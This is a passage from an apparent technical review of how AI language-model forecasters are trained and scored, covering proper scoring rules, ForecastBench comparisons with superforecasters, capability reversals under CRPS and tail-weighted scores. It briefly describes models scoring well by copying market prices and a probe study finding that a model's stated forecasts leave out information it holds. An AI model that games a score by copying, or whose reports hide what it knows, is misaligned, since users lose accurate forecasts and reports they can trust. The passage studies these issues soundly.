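A team can also use the score to train a model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues did this in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), using the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 7,076 questions based on news events, 27% of which resolved Yes. The model answered each question eight times. The training program scored each forecast against the outcome, subtracted the average of the eight scores from each score, and made the responses with above-average scores more likely.

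The researchers repeated the training with five strictly proper scoring rules. One of them, Beta(2,8), gives most weight to decision thresholds around 12.5%, and another, Beta(8,8), to thresholds around 50%. The table gives the results on 965 new questions, 28.5% of which resolved Yes. A statistical model splits each improvement into three parts, shown in the last three columns as percentages of the untrained model's score: a better average level (bias), a better ability to tell events apart (information), and less random variation (noise).

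| Trained on | Brier score | From bias | From information | From noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.186 | – | – | – |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Log score | 0.165 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Reduced bias accounts for most of the improvement under four of the five rules, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Since the correct answer was Yes for fewer than three in ten questions, the untrained model probably gave change too high a probability, and training moved its forecasts towards the base rate.

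However, training made the models slightly better at telling apart events that happened and events that did not. Given one of each, the untrained model gave the higher probability to the event that happened 72% of the time. After training on either the Brier or the log score, the figure was 74%, averaged over three training runs each. A constant forecast of 28.5% would get 50% on this test and a Brier score of 0.204. The trained models therefore did not simply fall back on the base rate, which rewarding only the outcome may encourage, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

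#### How training could create a status-quo habit

Details of the training method can stop a proper score from rewarding honesty. The standard version divides the differences between scores by their spread within each group of answers. Turtel and colleagues left this step out because it changes the incentives the scoring rule creates.

Suppose an event has a 4% chance of happening, and the model gives two forecasts, 1% and 5%. If the event does not happen, the 1% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.0024. If it does happen, the 5% forecast is better by 0.0776. On average the 5% forecast scores better by 0.0008, as it should, because it is closer to 4%. Dividing the difference by the spread of the two scores makes it the same size in both cases. The program then rewards the 1% forecast 96% of the time and the 5% forecast only 4% of the time, by equal amounts, which pushes the model towards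 the less accurate forecast of 1%.

Chance can have a similar effect. If none of the rare events in the training data happened, training rewards lower forecasts on all of those questions.

Training for too long is another risk. Once a model has trained on a question, the best-scoring forecast is 0% or 100%, depending on the answer. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that repeated training on outcomes can drive forecasts towards these extremes, and treats such forecasts as a sign that the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly. It suggests stopping training early.

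Turtel and colleagues treated any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, which limits the log score's penalty to about 6.9. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.0001% therefore earn the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to distinguish between them. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains a forecasting agent mainly on the Brier score, notes that a log score with such a floor is not exactly proper.

### Copying the market price

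When a prompt includes a market price, a model can score well by repeating it without studying the event. Status-quo forecasting can also score well without such study, but a model that copies the market will forecast a 90% chance of a large change if the market price implies one. It will also repeat any errors the market makes about rare events.

According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. This suggests that the model copied the prices but does not prove it, since an independent forecaster who agreed closely with the market would produce the same figure.

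ForecastBench's organisers run their own test models on the same questions with and without the market price, which gives clearer evidence of how much the price helps. Dominus found that the models' median Brier Index on market questions was 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecast worse on average.

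Dominus also tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 of them did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some entries will beat any benchmark by luck.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the entrants because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due, while the price in the prompt was ten days older. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the later price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entrant who copied the older price would lose by 0.0076 on average. Dominus also compared 273 leaderboard entries with the score for copying the older price, and 204 (75%) did no better. This count does not account for luck, but it suggests that most entries do not improve on the price in the prompt.

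Better research can change this. On 76 market questions, AIA Forecaster's designers compared models with and without the ability to search the news, while blocking the main prediction-market sites:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Model without search or price | 0.116 |
| Model with price, no search | 0.103 |
| Price alone | 0.096 |
| Model with search, no price | 0.085 |
| Model with search and price | 0.075 |

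The model with search beat the market price without access to that price. But on 1,610 harder forecasts about heavily traded markets, the full system did worse than the price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better).

A model can be worse than the market and still know something the market does not. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, measured this by moving an outside forecast g part of the way towards a model's forecast f:

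g + λ(f − g).

They chose the λ that reduced the Brier score most and called that reduction the model's combination value. If the model copies the outside forecast, f − g is zero and so is the combination value. In their tests, showing the models the outside forecast cut the combination value by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072.

The models in that study were older open ones without news search. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the outside forecasts, which came from markets, forecasting crowds and statistical models. But combining the models' independent forecasts with the outside ones gave a 3.4% improvement over the outside forecasts alone. A designer who wants new information from a model should therefore ask for its forecast before showing it the market price.

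### Parity with superforecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. In preliminary results, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions.

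Parity here means that the tests found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between these AI systems and the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The institute noted that the results fit parity better than an AI lead, but that they could change as more questions resolve. It also noted that the comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

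Good Judgment replied that the institute had compared AI systems that kept improving with a single set of human forecasts. The superforecasters had worked largely alone in July 2024 and barely updated their answers, although discussion and updating are central to their method. Good Judgment also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need little judgment about novel events, and that nobody had examined whether the top systems were copying market prices.

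The complaint about copying also applies to the humans. Dominus found that the superforecasters saw market prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% looked about right. On the market questions that had resolved by August, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the later market price, which nobody had seen, by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively. Each lead is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus defends considering the two comparisons separately because the July debate had singled them out before the analysis.

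Good Judgment cites the US Federal Reserve's September 2025 decision as evidence of human skill. Superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* was at times below 90%. The cut happened, so the 100% forecast scored best, but one outcome cannot show that 100% was a better estimate than 95%. If the Federal Reserve had held rates, the 100% forecast would have received an infinite penalty under the log score.

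Good Judgment also mentions Metaculus's reports that professional forecasters beat AI by a large margin in every quarterly contest. That was true in spring 2025, when a team of bots trailed the professionals by 20 points, but by spring 2026 the bots trailed by 1.25 points (95% confidence interval from 4.87 behind to 2.37 ahead). The professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Metaculus contest has an advantage over many other comparisons because its questions are about the future. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of several analyses, notes that most claims of bots matching the best humans come from tests on questions that had already resolved.

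None of these comparisons shows how well AI systems or humans forecast rare events. The 95% confidence interval for Cassi's lead over the market runs from 0.006 to 0.040 per question. Rounding a 2% chance down to zero worsens a system's score by only 0.0004 on average, so a system could do this on every such question without visibly changing its rank. The evidence on humans is even weaker, because the superforecasters have only 57 resolved market questions and a test of 2% forecasts needs several hundred.

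## Do more capable models look better or worse when the tails are scored?

A yes-or-no question about a number tests a forecast at one threshold and doesn't measure how far beyond it the forecaster expected the number to go. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026), Merrill and colleagues found that this omission can determine whether more capable language models look better or worse. On questions about the same simulated world, more capable models did better when the questions were yes-or-no, but worse at long range when the questions were numerical and scored with CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every threshold.

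The two scores can diverge, as an invented example shows. A town has 100 cases of a disease this month, and the question is whether it will have more than 200 next month. Two forecasters give an 80% chance of 100 cases again. The first puts the remaining 20% on 300 cases, and the second puts it on 10,000. A third, status-quo forecaster is certain of 100.

| Forecast | Cases next month | Brier score on "more than 200?" | CRPS |
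|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on 300 | 100 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 20% on 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 396 |
| Certain of 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% on 300 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 9,828 |
| 20% on 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.64 | 6,336 |
| Certain of 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 9,900 |

The first two forecasters tie on the yes-or-no question whatever happens. Under CRPS, the one who allowed for 10,000 cases loses by 388 in an ordinary month and wins by 3,492 in an outbreak. If these are the only two outcomes, the higher forecast has the better average score when the chance of an outbreak is above 10%. Below 10%, even the status-quo forecaster has a better average score. CRPS therefore doesn't consistently favour high or low tails, but a test made up mostly of ordinary months will favour low ones.

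### Forecasting a strategy game

The simulated world comes from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) turns it into a benchmark. A model reads a report of roughly 300 lines on a game at turn 60, including the history of each civilisation's money, population and territory. It then makes forecasts for seven later turns, spaced 30 apart, from turn 90 to turn 270. The computer continues the game to produce the answers, so nobody has to wait for them and they can't have been in any model's training data.

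The benchmark has 4,655 yes-or-no questions and 2,310 numerical ones, drawn from 11 game worlds. One numerical question is how many cities the Komi civilisation will have at turn 240, and the paired yes-or-no question is whether it will have more than 25. For each numerical question, the model estimates five quantiles, written p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90. The p10, for example, is the value that the model estimates the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below.

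All nine models that Lee and colleagues examined closely could read the reports, with Brier scores below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself. Forecasting was much harder, and their average Brier score for turn 270 was 0.264, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. A model that scores better than others in this test is therefore not necessarily a good forecaster.

Merrill and colleagues ranked models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many AI benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and uses each model's best result on each benchmark, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

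The 29 models in the study have capability scores ranging from 114 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 155 for Claude Opus 4.6. Eighteen of them score between 143 and 155, and Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5 alone is 147 to 156, so the ranking of the stronger models is imprecise. However, random errors in a ranking usually weaken a correlation and rarely create one.

### The ranking reverses

The study measures the link between capability and accuracy with a rank correlation, ρ, which is +1 if more capable models always forecast better, −1 if they always forecast worse, and 0 if there is no relation.

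| Forecasts | Score | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | Brier | +0.45 |
| Numerical questions, all six quantities, turn 270 | CRPS | −0.42 |
| Numerical questions, four quantities that often fall | CRPS | −0.51 |
| The same forecasts of those four quantities, turned into yes-or-no forecasts | Brier | +0.50 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they score the same forecasts. For each quantity and date, Merrill and colleagues took the median outcome as a threshold, used a model's five quantiles to estimate its probability of a higher number, and calculated a Brier score for that probability. More capable models again scored better, so question wording cannot explain the reversal. The forecasting period cannot explain it either, because Lee and colleagues found a correlation of +0.56 on yes-or-no questions for turn 270 alone.

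The reversal appears only at long range and only for the four quantities that often fall, which are a civilisation's treasury, territory, population and number of cities. At turn 270, capability correlated negatively with performance on all four, but only the correlation for treasury (−0.46) was statistically significant by itself. More capable models did slightly better on the number of technologies, which cannot fall, and on the overall game score.

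Several models in the study are closely related, which could make a chance pattern look reliable. Merrill and colleagues therefore repeated the turn-270 test with only the most capable model from each of 16 release families, and the correlation strengthened to −0.68. In a similar check on the ten OpenAI models alone, it was −0.80.

### What happens at the 90th percentile

A CRPS calculated from quantiles is an average of separate penalties, one for each quantile. In the formula that Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, give, the penalty for a quantile q at level τ is

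2 × (1{y ≤ q} − τ) × (q − y),

where y is the outcome and 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is no higher than q and 0 otherwise. For p90, each unit by which the forecast is too high costs 0.2, and each unit by which it is too low costs 1.8. A forecaster does best by setting p90 at a level that the outcome exceeds 10% of the time.

Merrill and colleagues found that most of the more capable models' shortfall in score came at p90, which they set higher than less capable models did. By one measure, the higher p90s were an improvement. On the four quantities that often fall, 90% of outcomes at turn 270 should have been below p90. For the average model only 61% were, but more capable models came closer to 90% (ρ = +0.53).

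A p90 can become better calibrated and still get a worse score, because calibration depends on how often outcomes exceed it, while the penalty depends on how far away they are. Suppose a model raises its p90 from 100 to 10,000. If the outcome is 250, it no longer exceeds the p90, but the penalty rises from 270 to 1,950. If the outcome is 50, the penalty rises from 10 to 1,990. The higher p90 gets a smaller penalty only if the outcome is above 1,090.

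The more capable models made trend forecasts, which assume that growth continues, so whenever growth stopped, their CRPS worsened with the size of the overshoot. When outcomes reached the upper tail, their higher p90s improved their scores. The correlation of −0.42 is therefore no evidence that capable models neglect large outcomes, since they allowed for such outcomes more than weaker models did.

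In the game, the models did neglect one kind of disaster, the collapse of a civilisation's treasury. The treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of worlds, and at the last two dates about half of all treasury outcomes were below the models' p10, when a tenth should have been. Across the four quantities, the share of outcomes below p10 had no relation to capability (ρ = +0.01), so more capable models were neither better nor worse at anticipating these collapses.

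### Epidemics that stop growing

To find out what triggers the reversal, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered. New infections each day are

β × S × I / N,

where β is the transmission rate. Cases grow exponentially at first, then slow as fewer people remain susceptible. At some point between day 70 and day 149, an intervention also cuts β by 30–70%.

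The language models saw 60 days of unlabeled case counts and forecast up to 210 days ahead. Following the trend for that long gives absurd results, because growth of 10% a day would multiply cases by nearly 500 million, and no simulated population was larger than one million. Under CRPS, more capable models tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.57 between capability and accuracy.

Merrill and colleagues compared these epidemics with series that grow in a straight line and then crash. More capable models did better on these series, with correlations of +0.52 when the crash was temporary and +0.70 when it was permanent. Another passage of the paper calls the temporary-crash result null, but that would not be a reversal either. A crash alone therefore doesn't produce the reversal, and the growth before it has to accelerate. They did not test accelerating growth that never breaks,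 where following the trend would presumably have been the right forecast.

#### Model size and post-training

Models with different index scores differ in many ways at once, so the correlations cannot show which difference matters. A second experiment directly varied model size and post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training. Every version continued the same 100 epidemic series and 100 straight-line series, ten times each. The table gives the average CRPS 210 days ahead, leaving out the highest and lowest 10% of series.

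| Model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth, no crash |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B, after | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B, before | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B, after | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Greater size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse. The larger model with post-training was worst by far, with an error of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ cases, more than four million times the world's population. For forecasts sixteen days ahead, the errors of the four versions were still within a factor of two of each other.

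Averages like these exaggerate the change in a typical series. For the smaller model, post-training raised the median CRPS only from 190 to 230, although scores became at least ten times worse on 41% of series. For the larger model, the median rose from 680 to 23,000, so forecasts became much worse on typical series too.

The models were given only a string of raw numbers to continue, with no instructions, which is far from how people use an assistant. Post-training combines several steps, including learning to follow instructions and learning from human ratings. Because Meta does not release the versions in between, the experiment cannot show which step made the predictions worse.

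### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

The best real-world evidence comes from measles in the United States before the vaccine. Merrill and colleagues used 1,339 series of weekly cases by state from 1928 to 1962, without selecting seasons for severity, and gave the models 12 weeks of each. Under CRPS, the correlation was −0.40 for forecasts 16 weeks ahead and −0.41 for 20 weeks. Without the three Mistral models, the 16-week correlation weakened to −0.20 and was not statistically significant.

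The researchers also turned the 16-week forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. More capable models had better Brier scores at all nine, with correlations from +0.28 to +0.55. Since CRPS covers every threshold, the reversal must come mainly from thresholds above the 90th percentile, and so from the probability models gave to case counts that measles rarely or never reached. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, whereas some of the best scored around 400 at 16 weeks.

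Merrill and colleagues recommend that benchmarks use CRPS, the log score, or Brier scores at several thresholds in the upper tail. Their measles results suggest that the Brier scores would miss the problem unless some thresholds were well above the 90th percentile.

The measles forecasts usually made the opposite error, expecting too few cases. For the average model at 16 weeks, 79% of outcomes were above p90 and 90% were above the median forecast. However, a small number of enormous overshoots dominated the average score. More capable models set a p90 that covered more of the outcomes (ρ = +0.54) but still ranked lower under CRPS. Expecting too few cases is closer to status-quo forecasting, although these figures don't show whether the models predicted no change or growth that was too slow.

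For the other three tests, the researchers chose periods because growth had already broken, so these tests don't measure how often the failure would occur in ordinary use. The correlation was −0.49 for COVID-19 cases in 60 countries. The reversal also appeared in house prices in 19 US metropolitan areas and in 12 episodes of hyperinflation, but Merrill and colleagues treat these two results as evidence only of direction because the samples are so small.

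#### Knowledge that does not reach the forecast

Telling the models what each data series measured removed the reversal for COVID-19 and reduced it for measles and house prices, but did not help with hyperinflation. The COVID-19 result may be partly due to recall, because a model told that a series tracks COVID-19 can draw on training data about the pandemic's course.

A lack of knowledge about the crises does not explain the hyperinflation failure. When Merrill and colleagues asked four models what was happening to each country's economy in the relevant period, 46 of 48 answers identified the crisis. Some models, such as Opus 4.6 in the Brazilian case, also mentioned a possible break in the trend while forecasting, then dropped the idea.

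*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers trained probes, which are small programs that read information from a network's internal activity, on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model. The probes gave better-calibrated probabilities than the model's stated forecasts, and the model's answer was largely fixed before it began its written reasoning. The calibration result also held in two other models. The study did not involve hyperinflation or runaway growth, so it supports only the general idea that a model can hold information that its stated forecast does not use.

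### Would the ranking reverse on another scale?

CRPS measures errors in the units of the forecast, such as cases or dollars. Bosse and colleagues show that, with exponential growth, this penalizes overestimating the growth rate more than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose 100 daily cases grow at a continuous rate of 5% a day for 30 days, reaching 448, and two forecasters each misjudge the rate by three percentage points. The one who expected 2% predicts 182 and is off by 266, while the one who expected 8% predicts 1,102 and is off by 654.

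Taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring makes the two errors equal. The score remains proper and measures how well a forecaster judged the growth rate. When Bosse and colleagues rescored forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub this way, the rankings changed. Models that missed the start of a wave did relatively worse, and models that missed the downturn after a peak were penalized less. Missing the downturn hurt the more capable language models' scores more than any other mistake.

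Overshooting is also an old problem in epidemic forecasting. *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (2023) studied conventional statistical and epidemiological models and used logarithms partly to limit the influence of extreme forecasts during exponential growth.

Merrill and colleagues defend sensitivity to huge overshoots because they regard the size of the overshoot as the failure a score should capture. That is reasonable for a hospital that would pay for every unused bed, but less convincing for a forecast of 10¹⁶ cases, which any planner would reject. Rescoring on a log scale would show how much of the reversal depends on such forecasts. The log score, which they also recommend, may not reproduce the reversal, because changing the forecasts' scale does not change the differences between forecasters' log scores.

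### What later and larger tests would have to settle

No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. The nearest comparison is *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), published a month earlier, which asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions from the news. The best model's ranges contained the answer 79% of the time, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. This fits the finding that more capable models set better-calibrated upper limits, but it does not test the reversal, which depends on how far forecasts overshoot.

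Low reasoning effort is another possible cause. In the epidemic, measles and price tests, nearly all models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, whereas the capability index uses each model's best results. Merrill and colleagues reran three strong models with extended reasoning on eight measles seasons, only a small part of the data, and their long-range scores barely changed. In the game, the correlation among the 11 models that reasoned by default was −0.56, just short of significance with so few models, so low effort is unlikely to explain the game results.

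Newer models also fall outside the range of capability that the study tested. Epoch AI's index puts GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, released in April and June 2026, at about 161, six points above the most capable model tested. The trend was downward among the tested models, which scored from 114 to 155, but extending it to 161 would be extrapolation.

The game could also help determine whether the high upper tails were mistaken. Each world has so far been played out only once, so a p90 far above the outcome may have been a sensible allowance for growth that happened not to continue. Lee and colleagues propose replaying each world many times from turn 60 with different random events, then comparing forecasts with how often each outcome occurs.

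## Can a scoring rule reward foresight of rare events without rewarding false alarms?

A scoring rule can, on average, reward foresight of rare events without rewarding false alarms if organisers choose in advance which probabilities matter most and grade every forecast, including those for days when nothing happened. People more often judge forecasts only after a disaster. In 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people around the Italian city of L'Aquila, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) puts the estimated chance of an earthquake above magnitude 5.5 in the area, as of a few days earlier, at about 1 in 1,000. Scientists who had announced that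 figure would still have looked badly wrong after the earthquake.

### Grading only the disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes how evaluating forecasts only after a catastrophe rewards forecasters who always predict one. Suppose each event has a 2% chance of happening. On the questions where the event happens, a forecaster who always says 100% gets a perfect Brier score of 0, and one who honestly says 2% gets 0.96. Over all the questions, the first forecaster averages 0.98 and the second 0.0196, but evaluators who look only at the catastrophes leave out the false alarms.

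Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance of that part, and the outcomes have a standard deviation of 1. The perfect forecaster knows the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster knows only the overall distribution of outcomes. The extremist knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The log score has its sign flipped so that lower is better in every column.

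| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, highest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, highest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. Those outcomes average about 2.1, mostly because the noise happened to be large. The perfect forecaster could not have predicted the noise and expected about 0.7 in those cases, while the extremist expected about 3.2, which is closer. When the predictable part is large compared with the noise, the perfect forecaster scores better than the extremist on the extreme cases too, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

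The same reversal appeared in real forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Over all quarters, a model that let its volatility change over time beat a simpler model, with a CRPS of 0.292 against 0.330 for the current quarter (lower is better). On roughly the tenth of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model scored slightly better, 0.654 against 0.659. Grading only the quarters with high inflation made all four models look better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than at forecasting it for the current quarter.

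A milder version of the same fix counts every question but gives extra weight to those where the event happened. This also makes dishonesty pay. If each event counts w times as much as a non-event, a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected Brier score by reporting

wp / (wp + 1 − p).

If a question counts ten times when the event happens (w = 10) but only once when it doesn't, a forecaster who believes the chance is 2% gets the best expected score by reporting 17%. This distortion arises because the weight depends on the outcome. Organisers can count a question about a pandemic ten times without distorting forecasts if they do so whichever way it resolves.

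Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, describes an incentive to predict disaster. A forecast of a financial crisis is forgotten if the economy does well, but if the crisis comes, the forecaster gets television interviews and book sales. Tichy proposes grouping forecasts by the predicted value instead of the outcome. Suppose a supermarket has well-calibrated sales forecasts for 10,000 products. Every product that sold nothing had a forecast above zero, so an evaluator who looks only at the unsold products will conclude that the forecasts were too high. One who looks only at the best-sellers will usually conclude that they were too low. An evaluator who looks at all the products with a forecast of ten will find that they sold about ten on average.

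Evaluators can check crisis forecasts the same way, by seeing whether a crisis follows about 10% of the forecasts that gave it a 10% chance. This exposes forecasters who overstate the risk, but someone who gives the base rate every year passes, so evaluators still need a score that rewards giving higher probabilities before crises than at other times.

### Weighting thresholds instead of outcomes

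The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, which suggests a legitimate way to emphasise extremes. Gneiting and Ranjan proposed in 2011 to give some thresholds more weight than others. Their threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than z, y is the result, and w(z) is a weight that organisers fix beforehand. Setting w(z) to 1 above some high level and 0 below it leaves only the questions about extremes. Every forecast still gets a grade on those questions, whether or not anything extreme happened, and the score remains proper.

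In the earlier example of a town with 100 cases of a disease, two forecasters put 80% on no change and differ on the remaining 20%, and a third is certain of no change. The table counts only thresholds of 1,000 cases or more.

| Forecast | Score if there are 100 cases | Score if there are 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on 300 | 0 | 9,000 |
| 20% on 10,000 | 360 | 5,760 |
| Certain of 100 | 0 | 9,000 |

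The forecaster who allowed for 300 cases now ties with the one who allowed for no change, because neither gave any chance to an outbreak above 1,000. The forecaster who allowed for 10,000 cases still scores worse in every ordinary month, and has the better average score only if the chance of such an outbreak is above 10%. The break-even point is the same under the ordinary CRPS, so the weighting does not reward false alarms any more than the ordinary CRPS does.

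Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk proposed two similar versions of the log score in 2011. Write f for the forecast's probability density and r for the level above which outcomes count as extreme. In their simplest forms, with lower scores better, they are:

- The censored likelihood score is −ln f(y) if the outcome is above r, and −ln F(r) if it is not. Below r, only the total probability that the forecaster gave to an ordinary outcome matters.
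- The conditional likelihood score is −ln( f(y) / (1 − F(r)) ) if the outcome is above r, and 0 if it is not.

The conditional score evaluates forecasts only when a disaster occurs, yet it is proper because it divides by 1 − F(r), the forecast probability of a disaster. As a result, it measures how well a forecaster predicted the severity of a disaster and gives no credit for predicting that one was likely. A forecaster who gave the disaster a 50% chance and one who gave it a chance of one in a million get the same score if they agreed on how bad it would be.

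On Lerch and colleagues' simulated data, all three scores ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last. The threshold-weighted CRPS, for example, was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (2026) applies censoring to the whole path of a time series, such as the load on a data centre's power supply, where the rare surges matter most.

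However, weighting the tail does not make a small sample more informative. Lerch and colleagues drew 100 outcomes at a time from a distribution with a heavy upper tail and compared two imperfect forecasts. One was a normal distribution, whose tail is too thin, and the other was an equal mixture of that normal distribution and the true one. The mixture is the better forecast under any proper score. Yet as they raised the threshold, tests based on the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score favoured the mixture less often and the normal distribution more often. When none of the 100 outcomes exceeds the threshold, the score depends only on how much probability each forecast puts above it, and the forecast that puts less there wins, just as "always No" wins on a set of questions without events.

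Theory also gives a reason not to expect much from weighting. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, shows that if one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test compares the probabilities that the two forecasts gave to the data. The ordinary log score already makes that comparison. In the simulations where the lemma applied, the log score detected the wrong forecast more often than the weighted scores did at extreme thresholds.

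Most AI benchmarks have not used tail weights. Prophet Arena, a live benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), averages Brier scores, and Merrill and colleagues list ForecastBench and several other benchmarks that report only yes-or-no or threshold measures. Such measures would have hidden the reversal these researchers found between capability and accuracy.

### Counting only thresholds below 5%

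Yes-or-no questions allow the same approach, but the thresholds are now probabilities at which someone would take a precaution. The Brier score weights these evenly from 0 to 1. Flores and colleagues derive versions of the Brier and log scores that count only a chosen range. For thresholds below 5%, a forecast of q gets a Brier-type score of

- min(q, 0.05)² if the event does not happen, and
- (1 − min(q, 0.05))² − 0.9025 if it does.

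In other words, organisers cap every forecast at 5% and calculate the Brier score as usual. The 0.9025 is the same for everyone, so it does not affect comparisons.

With the new weights, forecasts of 40% and 60% get the same score, so skill at coin tosses no longer counts. Of Paleka and colleagues' two specialists, the one who was good at coin tosses won under the ordinary Brier score, but the one who foresees every rare event now wins by 0.0006 to 0.0018.

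The comparison between forecasts of 2% and 0% does not change, because neither is above 5%. The gap and its random variation are the same as under the ordinary Brier score, so the sample-size formula still gives 784 questions. Multiplying all the weights by 100 would enlarge the gap and the variation equally.

Weighting removes noise from other questions. Suppose a benchmark pairs each 2% question with a coin toss, to which the honest forecaster assigns 45% and the status-quo forecaster 55%. Neither has an advantage on the coin tosses, but each toss moves the difference in their Brier scores by 0.1 one way or the other. The benchmark would then need about 250,000 questions of each kind before the honest forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. A weighting that counts only thresholds below 5% brings this back to 784. Reporting the rare questions separately would do the same.

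Moving the weight to even lower thresholds can reduce the number further, but only to a point. At a single threshold θ below p, an honest forecast of p gains 1 − θ over a forecast of zero when the event happens and loses θ when it does not. The number of questions needed is then

n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − θ)².

For p = 2%, the number of questions is 784 at a threshold of 1% and 217 at a threshold of 0.1%. As the threshold θ approaches zero, the number approaches 4(1 − p)/p, or 196. In this comparison, any mixture of thresholds behaves like a single threshold between 0 and p, so no choice of weights can bring the number below 196. About four events would be expected among that many questions.

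Very low thresholds also let alarmists off lightly. As Dimitriadis and colleagues note, a score at a single threshold can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it. At a threshold of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 90% about everything ties with one who correctly says 2%. Spreading the weight from 0 to 5% is a compromise, as the expected scores show (lower is better):

| Forecast | True chance 2% | True chance 4% |
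|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.0016 | 0.0023 |
| Always 0% | 0.0020 | 0.0039 |
| Always 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |

Honest forecasts have the best average score in both columns. But when the true chance is 4%, a forecaster who always says 100% scores almost as well as an honest one, and much better than one who always says 0%. That is reasonable if the score is meant for people who would take precautions at any risk above 5%, since they would do the same thing at 6% as at 100%, but it would be a poor guide for anyone else.

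### Tails that no proper score can pin down

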